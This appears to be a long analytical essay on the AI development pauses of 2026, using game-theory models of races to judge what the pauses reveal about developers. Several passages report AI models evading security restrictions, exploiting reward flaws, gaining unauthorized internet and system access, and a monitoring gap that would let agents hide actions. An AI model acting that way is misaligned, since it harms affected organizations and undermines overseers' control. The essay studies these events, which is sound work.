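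In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option that it did not plan to take and would probably never take, while it continued to rush ahead. He called Anthropic's statement an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" and thought it was well timed for the company's stock market listing.

In its text, Anthropic offered a reply of sorts by arguing that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. Marcus saw the reference to the "least cautious actors" as an excuse. Nolan reports that experts also make Anthropic's argument. But a careless company could make it too, and the same is true of the similar argument in Anthropic's scaling policy.

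Marcus seems right, at least about what Anthropic stood to lose. The statement gave no date or test result that would oblige Anthropic to stop, so the company could not break its word and had nothing to lose by giving it. A firmer promise, to pause if all its main rivals did, would still have risked little. If there were a 5% chance of that, the careless developer in the earlier example would expect to lose only 2 by keeping such a promise. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, though only for weeks.

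### Asking the government for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option.

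The statement differs from a developer's assurance that it is careful, because the signatories wanted the government to build tools that might later restrain them. Cheap talk can be informative if careful and careless developers want different responses, and a careless developer might not want such tools to exist. But its reluctance would matter only if its support significantly affected whether the tools were built. Suppose the tools would lower its payoff by 40, and endorsing the statement raised the chance of getting them by two percentage points. The expected loss from endorsing would be 0.8, so the developer would endorse the statement for even a small improvement in its reputation. A careless developer with a long lead might even welcome tools that could halt its rivals' progress.

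The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was much more impressed. He took the statement as strong evidence that many people at these companies expected progress to accelerate soon and were terrified of the consequences. This seems a fair reading of at least some of the signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that since no developer was willing to stop unilaterally, they had to coordinate to survive.

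Signing was easier at some companies than at others. Andrew Trask, quoted by Zvi, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. An employee at either company risked little by signing and may even have felt some pressure to. A signature from someone whose company's leaders opposed the statement would have been better evidence of concern. Zvi noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

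The statement's vague wording also made it easy to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected to the hedge that society "may need" to buy time. He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories meant human extinction. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that bolder language would have attracted fewer names. Both could be right, since a vaguer statement gets more signatures but each one is weaker evidence of what the signer believes or would give up.

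Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and having countries cooperate. The last two proposals depend on what others do, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting them. But the company committed to admitting evaluators whether or not anyone else did.

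That commitment doesn't depend on a trigger that might never come, so Anthropic has to start keeping it soon, and outsiders can find out fairly quickly if it doesn't. It belongs in the last row of the table above, where even a moderate penalty deters a careless developer. Once evaluators are at work, the company also bears an installment cost in staff time and lost secrecy. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If both companies keep their word, the promise won't help outsiders tell them apart, unless one gives its evaluators noticeably less access than the other.

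## How do rivals respond to a pause?

Rivals can learn more from a pause than regulators or investors can, because they build similar systems and can compare the pause with their own evidence. They can pause too, or take the customers and the lead that the paused developer gives up. Economists have studied these responses mostly in models of research races, where a firm that stops usually cannot start again.

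### One firm's exit as bad news

Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, modelled two firms racing for the same invention. Neither knows how feasible it is, but each begins with private evidence. A firm pays a steady cost to stay in the race and sees only whether its rival is still there. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, and a firm that quits can't return. Both firms become more pessimistic as time passes without success, and a firm stays longer if its initial evidence was more promising.

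While its rival stays in the race, a firm knows only that the rival's evidence was good enough to keep it there this long. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the evidence was only just good enough, which is the worst case it still thought possible. Suppose the firm would quit if it put the chance of success below 30%. It might put the chance at 40% while its rival is racing and 25% once the rival has left. It then quits immediately and regrets not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. There is also a quitter's curse. The survivor now knows what both firms knew, so if it carries on, the quitter realizes that it left too soon.

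Outsiders can also learn from when firms pause. If all the evidence were public, firms with different costs would quit at different times. If they quit almost together, the first exit may have changed the second firm's mind, which suggests that they had private evidence about a common project. But in the model by Grenadier and colleagues, firms also quit together when a public shock gives them an excuse, so a cluster of AI pauses after an accident would be harder to interpret.

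A rival should lower its own estimate of a project's prospects less after a pause than after an exit, because a developer that can return needs less discouragement to stop. A rival also can't respond to a pause it doesn't notice. Moscarini and Squintani were considering the public abandonment of a project, and thought competitors were unlikely to observe a temporary suspension.

A rival's response also depends on which firm has better evidence. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2021) studied a similar race between an established firm and a startup that differ only in the quality of their evidence. Suppose an invention has a 50% chance of being feasible, the established firm's evidence is right 80% of the time and the startup's 60%, and research is worthwhile only if the chance is above 25%. If the established firm's evidence is unfavorable, it puts the chance at 20% and leaves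 early. A startup with favorable evidence then lowers its estimate from 60% to 27% and continues. A startup with unfavorable evidence lowers its estimate from 40% to 14% and quits too.

The startup can therefore learn from its rival cheaply, while the startup's evidence is too poor for the established firm to wait for. Awaya and Krishna show that in one equilibrium the startup wins more often and earns more, and that this is the only equilibrium if the established firm is much better informed. If the firms couldn't see each other's exits, the better-informed firm would earn more. They give the example of Sony, which publicly abandoned a new type of television screen in 2009, and other firms soon did the same.

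### When the bad news is about danger

In these models, a firm that continues after bad news risks only its own money. But if one AI developer discovers a danger and stops, the developer that continues may be the one with the poorest evidence about the danger, and its mistake would harm others too. A firm that abandons an unprofitable project would be happy to see its rival waste money on it, but a developer that stops because it fears a common disaster wants its rival to notice and stop too.

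A rival's decision depends on whether the other firm is still developing the technology, as well as on how dangerous the rival thinks the technology is. Suppose the rival gains 30 by carrying on and would lose 80 in a disaster, which happens if the technology is dangerous and at least one firm continues. While the other firm is still developing, the rival can't prevent a disaster by stopping, so it carries on however worried it is. Once the other firm stops, the rival can prevent a disaster by stopping too. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, it expects to lose 16 by carrying on, which is less than the 30 it gains, so it continues. If the pause raises its estimate to 50%, it expects to lose 40, so it stops.

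A pause may warn a rival of danger, but it may also leave the rival more customers. If continuing is then worth 45 to the rival and it expects to lose 30 from the danger, it will continue despite the warning. If it also counted an expected harm of 20 to other people, the total expected loss would be 50 and it would stop.

The rival's response also depends on why it thinks the first firm paused. If it thinks the firm stopped only out of concern for harm, or because its progress had stalled, the rival's estimate stays at 20% and it sees the pause mainly as an opportunity. A developer that wants rivals to pause too therefore has to convince them that it stopped because it found something.

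Rivals can also infer too much from each other's decisions to continue. When firms are racing for an invention, a firm can reasonably take some reassurance from a rival that stays in the race. In AI, that reassurance may be misplaced because the rival may have ignored an alarm, as in the earlier model of halts.

### How far would two firms race?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) cite this exchange and ask why firms that would all like to stop might fail to do so.

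In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the technology also creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This risk depends on how far the leading firm has advanced and disappears only once both have stopped, so a firm that stops alone is still exposed to it.

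Suppose for now that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that the technology then advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It also advances no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival were frozen at its current level. Such a firm is as optimistic as possible about competition, because it expects any further progress to put it ahead. It carries on only while the proportional gain in profit from advancing exceeds the rate of disaster λ:

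$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(t_i, t_j)}{\partial t_i} > \lambda(t_i)$$

Here π is the firm's profit, t<sub>i</sub> is its technology, and t<sub>j</sub> is its rival's technology. Setting the two technologies equal gives the upper bound, and holding the rival's technology at its starting level gives the lower bound.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a growing market. Advancing increases a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 through market growth and, when the firms are level, at a further 0.5 through a larger market share. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially to 0.8 at the technology's upper bound of 3.5. If its rival stays at the starting level, a firm has less market share left to win as it advances, so its combined rate of gain falls. The rate of disaster overtakes it when the technology reaches 1.9, where both are about 0.43.

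Neither firm goes beyond the upper bound because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. One firm may also stop earlier. Its rival then continues for a while but can stop before the upper bound, because it may have less to gain from advancing if its competitor stays behind. A pause by one firm can therefore restrain its rival by changing the rival's incentives, even if it reveals no new information.

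### How quickly must a rival notice?

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival learns of a stop only after a random lag. During that lag, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still at risk of disaster.

For example, suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profit by about 6%, a year of its rival's progress lowers it by about 3%, and racing carries an 8% annual risk of disaster. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Because the risk exceeds the 6% gain, each firm would stop if it knew that the other had. The paper's formulas then give these values, in multiples of current annual profit:

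- 10 if both firms stop now
- 6.7 if both race forever
- 4.8 if a firm stops and its rival never does

If the rival stops as soon as it notices, the first firm to stop gets

$$V_{\text{first}} = 4.8 + 5.2 \times \frac{\omega}{\omega + 0.21}$$

where ω is one divided by the average lag in years. With a one-year lag this is 9.1, much better than racing forever. At a lag of a little over eight years it falls to 6.7. If the lag is longer than that, neither firm gains by stopping first, so both may race until disaster strikes even though both would prefer to stop. With a shorter lag, every equilibrium ends in a stop, at least when risk and growth are constant as they are here.

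Each firm would rather stop second, because continuing until it sees that the other has stopped gives it a small lead and keeps it from falling behind. Both may therefore overshoot the point where they ought to stop, each hoping that the other will stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition. Shortening the lag in detecting a stop reduces the gain from stopping second but not the losses from continuing together, so the firms stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

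An eight-year lag would be very unusual in such a fast-moving industry, so slow detection would probably not be the main obstacle to stopping in this example if firms could be sure that their rivals would respond.

### A rival that may never stop

A firm may doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that each firm has some chance of being a type that always continues. Other firms stop when stopping is in their interest. A firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being of this second type.

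There are now two ways to coordinate. A firm can stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows. If it trusts its rival with probability p, this is better than racing forever when

$$p\,V_{\text{first}} + (1-p) \times 4.8 \geq 6.7$$

With a one-year lag, p has to be at least 44%. Alternatively, both firms can plan to stop on the same date, but each will then be tempted to keep racing while it checks that the other has stopped. A firm that checks gets 9.8 if its rival has stopped, almost as much as the 10 it would get by stopping on time, and it avoids being left behind if its rival never stops. A firm will therefore keep to the date only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will too.

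Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also makes a common stopping date harder to keep, since each firm loses less by waiting to check that the other has stopped. The table shows both effects and what they imply when each firm is 70% confident that it can trust the other.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome at 70% trust, if both firms are willing to stop |
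|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 68% | No level is enough | They may stop together or race forever |
| 6 years | 73% | 82% | They race forever |
| 4 years | 78% | 67% | At most a 75% chance that they race forever |
| 1 year | 91% | 44% | At most an 11% chance |
| 1 month | 99% | 37% | At most a 6% chance |

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three regions. At low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, firms might stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. At high trust, each firm would rather stop first than race forever, so an endless race is unlikely. In the table, with a six-year lag, trust is low below 73% and high above 82%. With a lag of four years or less, there is no intermediate region, because stopping first requires less trust than keeping to a common stopping date.

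When trust is 70% and a disaster would take twelve and a half years to arrive on average, cutting the time rivals take to notice a stop from ten years to six makes things worse. The plan to stop together no longer works, but nobody is yet willing to stop first. The harm occurs only when this lag is between about four and eight years, and shortening it below that range makes things better. In the paper's own example, the technology is much more dangerous and trust is only about 8%. The harmful lags there run from roughly half the average wait for a disaster to a little over twice that wait, or about 7 to 28 months if the average wait is one year. Faster detection is therefore most likely to backfire if rivals are slow to notice a stop and disaster could come soon.

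A firm will not pause first unless it trusts its rival enough, even if the rival would notice the pause immediately. In the example with an 8% risk, that trust must be at least 36%.

In this model, a rival that sees a firm stop knows for certain that the firm was willing to, because the unwilling type never stops. Firms have no other private characteristics. All the firms that might stop are careless developers with the same technology and the same evidence, and they fear a disaster only because it would put them out of business. A stop therefore shows that a firm responds to incentives, not that it cares about anyone else, knows of a danger or has stopped making progress.

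The signal is also perfect only because stopping is permanent. If firms could resume, a firm that planned to race could pause for a week to persuade its rival to stop for good. The same problem arises for reputations in general in Starkov's model.

### Pauses that firms can reverse

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full-speed racing. The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents how far alignment research or public institutions have come. The threshold advances at a constant rate, more slowly than a firm that races. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. A firm that has passed it remains dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up.

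The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, advancing together at the speed of the threshold. Suppose profits respond to progress as before and the threshold advances at half of full speed. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, but they avoid the risk from racing. Both therefore prefer pacing if that risk is above 1.5% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 3 percentage points of annual profit growth, because its own progress adds 3% instead of 6%. It is willing to do this, at least briefly, if the annual risk is above 3%.

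In general, if safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α while its rival's lowers it at rate β, the two cutoffs are

$$(1-g)(\alpha - \beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

When the risk varies with the distance above the threshold, the paper replaces it with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. Of racing and permanent pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is below the lower cutoff, both are between the cutoffs, and only pacing is above the upper cutoff. These results concern strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. Faster progress on safety favours pacing. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.75% and 1.5%, so racing would not be an equilibrium at a 2% risk.

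Even in the pacing equilibrium, firms don't always slow down. If safety is far behind, waiting for it isn't worthwhile, and the leader keeps racing. If safety is closer, the leader may pause while the other firm races to catch up. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety if necessary and then advance at the pace of safety progress.

A rival that works at full speed during a pause may therefore still cooperate once it catches up. The leader can't tell from its behaviour, because a rival that will never slow down also works at full speed until it catches up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows to the speed of safety, and its rival catches up and keeps racing. The leader's payoff is then about 1.5% lower than if it had never slowed down. The same slowdown would have raised the leader's payoff if the rival had slowed down too after catching up.

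Firms can also use threats. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk is never above the upper cutoff, two firms that start level with safety can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both prefer it to racing. Each paces as long as the other does, and if one ends this pause, the other responds by racing forever.

The threat is less effective if a firm can hide its progress. In an extension, rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, a fixed time after building it. A firm that secretly races can therefore build up a lead before its rival reacts. If safe development runs at half speed, a two-year lag is long enough for the racing firm to gain a lead equal to a year of full-speed progress. The next table applies the paper's formula to the same example, assuming a constant risk whenever the leading deployed model is beyond the safety threshold.

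| Annual risk from racing | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 1.6% | 10 months |
| 2% | 4.6 years |
| 2.5% | 12 years |
| 4% | Any lag |

Hidden progress matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If a company kept its best models in-house for a year, pacing would be impossible at a 1.6% risk but not at 2%. This extension uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, and racing together is also an equilibrium in it at every lag and level of risk. A short lag therefore makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

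Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as Amodei proposed, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. In this extension, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection has no drawback because neither firm suspects that the other is unable to stop. If the extension included that suspicion, firms might again be tempted to wait for proof.

### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

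More openness about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that have to trade safety against performance in a race for a dangerous military technology. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find that they are far apart, but they may cut corners on safety to win if they find that they are close.

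Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public knowledge of capabilities could increase the danger, but in that model the slightest lead guaranteed victory. When luck plays a larger part, openness is often safer than secrecy, because states gain less by cutting corners on safety and only those that are nearly level still have much reason to do it.

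A pause by the leading developer can let its rivals catch up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, competition is most dangerous when competitors are level, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms must be level before they can coordinate their pace. The results differ mainly because the states in the first model choose their safety spending once, while the firms in the second can watch each other and slow down in response. A leader that pauses and lets others catch up is therefore betting that the developers will respond to each other once they are level.

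*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of races between states, finds that if the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A long pause by the leader could let it catch up and then use the technology.

### When does it pay to commit to slower work?

A developer could also promise to work more slowly and safely without stopping. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. It lists commitment devices among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments.

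A simpler race, with made-up numbers, shows how a firm could gain by committing itself. Each of two firms spends a share of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance of disaster equals the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed. The winner gains 10 if there is no disaster, and both firms lose 10 if there is one. In equilibrium, each spends 20% on speed and expects to gain 2.

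Suppose one firm commits to spending only 15% on speed. If its rival believes this, the rival cuts its own spending to about 18%, because it can win with less. The first firm then expects a payoff of 2.2, since the race is safer whoever wins. If the rival doesn't believe the commitment and stays at 20%, the first firm expects only 1.9, less than if it had promised nothing. The first firm would also be worse off if the rival ignored the commitment or responded by speeding up.

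The more firms an industry has, the less each one's commitment affects the race as a whole. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. Even with only two firms, a commitment benefits them unequally. In the example, the rival's expected gain rises from 2 to 2.8, much more than the committing firm's, so each firm would prefer the other to commit.

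## What did the pauses of 2026 reveal about the developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all paused some of their work in 2026, usually after one of their own models had done something alarming. The pauses are fairly good evidence that the companies had found real dangers. They are much weaker evidence of concern for others, because a developer that cared only about itself would probably have paused in most of these cases too.

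The table lists the main pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, except Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Several involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. Astra is a model OpenAI released in early September.

| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
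| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | 31 August |
| OpenAI, before July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Undisclosed | 20 July |
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | By 30 July |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
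| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Varied | 7 August |
| Anthropic, July to August | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | September |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | 28 September |
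| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | October, in its prospectus |

### How much did the companies stop?

No company stopped all its development. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that smaller training runs and tests continued while it held back the largest run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) likewise describes a pause in some aspects of training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused only its higher-risk training environments and that most reinforcement learning had since resumed. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* likens this to OpenAI's two-week pause, though apparently on a smaller scale.

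OpenAI's September pause was probably the broadest. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems before it resumed training on 1 October. Some escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. If this account is accurate, the company did useful work during the pause.

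It is harder to say whether the pauses were long enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and had to stop again about three weeks later. Either it had resumed too early, or the problem was harder to fix than it had thought.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to reach a reasonable safety standard rather than waiting for a fixed period. On this view, a short pause can show as much care as a long one if it ends when the work is done. But OpenAI set its own standard and decided when it had met it, so outsiders would struggle to tell a company that worked quickly from one that settled for a lower standard.

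### Pauses that the public didn't know about

Several of the pauses were over, or nearly over, before outsiders heard of them. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped using a model internally because the model kept working around security restrictions. The company gave no dates for the pause but had restored limited access several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic revealed at the end of August that it had frozen its training environments in April. It also revealed that in February it had thrown away three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after the model began to exploit flaws in the reward system.

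A developer can't earn trust from a pause that nobody outside knows about, unless it plans to reveal the pause later. These pauses were therefore probably not for show, and the companies must have had other reasons for them. Concern for others may have been one, but both companies also benefited directly. A model that keeps evading security is a liability to its developer. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including some broken tasks.

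The timing of OpenAI's announcement is more suspicious. OpenAI published it on 20 July, one day before announcing that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. This may be a coincidence, but a company that expected a scandal would have had good reason to show beforehand that it paused when its models misbehaved.

Hidden pauses can also mislead outsiders who compare developers by their announcements. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI described its own pause, and Axios reported that the two companies were publicly diverging. This looked like separation, with OpenAI as the more careful company, even though Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments was probably under way at the time. On 31 August, Anthropic listed that pause among the changes of the past month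 and said it had lasted several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it the next day.

OpenAI's pause also began before the company gave details of it on 18 August. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on 30 July that Altman had said the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause training. By 18 August, the two weeks were over and only the largest run and some other work remained on hold.

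The Astra slowdown was different because OpenAI volunteered it before anyone outside the company could have discovered the reason. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability. It gave the news first to Axios, which published *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) the same day. Of the summer's pauses, this one is closest to the earlier model of an informed developer, whose own tests detect a danger before the system does any harm.

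Anthropic began to investigate in July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and then found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its summer pause is therefore good evidence that the company had found a danger, but not that its tests could find one in time.

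### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That figure mainly reflects a lasting safeguard, though, which continues after a pause ends.

In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Altman still expected to release new models soon and thought the pause would affect more distant launches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does say that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But OpenAI released the model within five weeks of announcing that it might be critically dangerous.

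Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, about seven weeks after it halted GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited at most about seven weeks. OpenAI probably lost some sales, and the delay gave rivals a chance to win customers who wanted the best model available.

The September training pause may have been cheaper than it looks. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power. The company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training would have cost OpenAI less than usual if it could use some of its training computers to serve customers. The shortage also suggests that the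 summer's pauses had not driven many customers away.

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came in the spring, before the summer's incidents, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months, Anthropic gave up nearly 40 engineer-years of product work. But it wanted to protect a valuable model from theft, and a careless company would want that too.

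Anthropic's loss from the six-week delay in November is harder to estimate. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of lost progress would equal about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace. But Anthropic postponed only the first stage of training, so its researchers could keep improving models that had already passed that stage.

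One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training for some other models and was about to use its time and computers for the later stages anyway. In that case, the delay would have set it back little. Another commenter noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much during the autumn, so Anthropic would have lost less ground to its closest rival.

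Amodei also announced a smaller, recurring pause. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. METR's researchers believed that AI caused much of the speedup in Anthropic's progress. If so, Anthropic will give up the most by waiting when a new model is much better than the last, which is also when caution is most useful. The company calls the wait experimental, so it could presumably drop the policy if waiting set it back too much.

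### What could outsiders check?

Liu reports that internet users asked in August what evidence would let them verify OpenAI's security work, since otherwise they had to rely on the company's judgement.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The 22-day lag was twice as long as the pause. In the models of AI races, a firm that stops does so for good or for a long time, so a three-week lag would hardly matter. With a pause this short, a rival that stopped in response might have remained idle for weeks after OpenAI resumed.

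InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. If that is true, even a company with its own frontier models and expert staff couldn't tell how careful its competitors were.

Two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined some of OpenAI's safeguards and reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

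After its summer pauses, OpenAI published results suggesting that its newest model, Astra, was safer. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra might have behaved better than its predecessor even without a pause.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected that someone at Anthropic would speak out if the company secretly used its delay to race ahead. The chance of that happening seems a reasonable check on an outright lie. It would work less well if the delay was real but also convenient for the company, because employees would have no lie to expose.

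### Would a careless developer have done the same?

After the attack on Hugging Face, even a careless developer would have had good reason to pause. OpenAI's agents had also broken into four other services, Fortune reports, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Another serious attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. For instance, if a two-week pause cost $100 million and another attack would cost $2 billion, a purely selfish company would pause whenever pausing lowered the chance of an attack by more than five percentage points.

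OpenAI maintained that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra's test results support this, since Astra had no part in the attack and its results were a separate cause for alarm. OpenAI had written the threshold and run the tests itself, so it could probably have found grounds to wait before calling the model potentially critical, as a careless company might have done. By announcing its doubts, it took on stricter security requirements, and it later restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. But it would have faced far more blame if it had hidden the results and someone had then used Astra in a major attack.

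The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of caution at OpenAI. The company gave up a planned launch because, KTVU reports, its own researchers had raised concerns about the model's safety. A careless company with a model ready to sell would have been more tempted to release it with a warning. But the concerns also increased the legal risk of a release, because OpenAI could no longer claim ignorance if the model harmed a customer.

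OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had already left, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. A company that depends on researchers who care about safety has to take some precautions to keep them, even if its leaders care less. The pause may therefore reveal more about the people OpenAI employs than about its leaders' priorities.

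Anthropic's November delay is the only later training pause that did not follow an incident, according to the company. Without an incident, a careless developer would have had less reason to stop. It might still have wanted to protect its model better against theft, which was one of the delay's main purposes.

How much a pause reveals about a developer depends heavily on what triggered it. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would pause after a serious incident. Outsiders who initially saw a 50% chance that a developer was careful would raise their estimate to only 54% after it paused. Three such pauses would raise it to just 63%, assuming that each decision was independent, which is doubtful for pauses made by the same company a few weeks apart. Now suppose that 30% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones would pause without an incident.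 A single pause would then raise the estimate from 50% to 86%. If natural breaks in training meant that 20% of careless developers would pause, the estimate would rise to only 60%. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore be the most informative pause of the year or one of the least informative, depending on what the company had planned to do in that time.

### Were the companies preparing to sell shares?

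Both companies were preparing for stock market listings in the summer of 2026. A pause could have helped a company's listing by preventing another embarrassing incident beforehand, or by making the company look responsible.

But a pause could also have made investors worry about growth, especially at OpenAI. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster and had earned more than $11.5 billion that quarter. Growing revenue made a short pause easier to afford, although these figures are from before the July attack. A company that needed to catch up with its rival before a listing would normally have wanted to release new models sooner.

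Anthropic's conduct only partly fits this explanation. If it had wanted investors to reward it for caution, it could have announced its summer pauses immediately. It did disclose the training delay before its listing, but as a business risk. Amodei drew attention to the delay only after the company had raised $81 billion.

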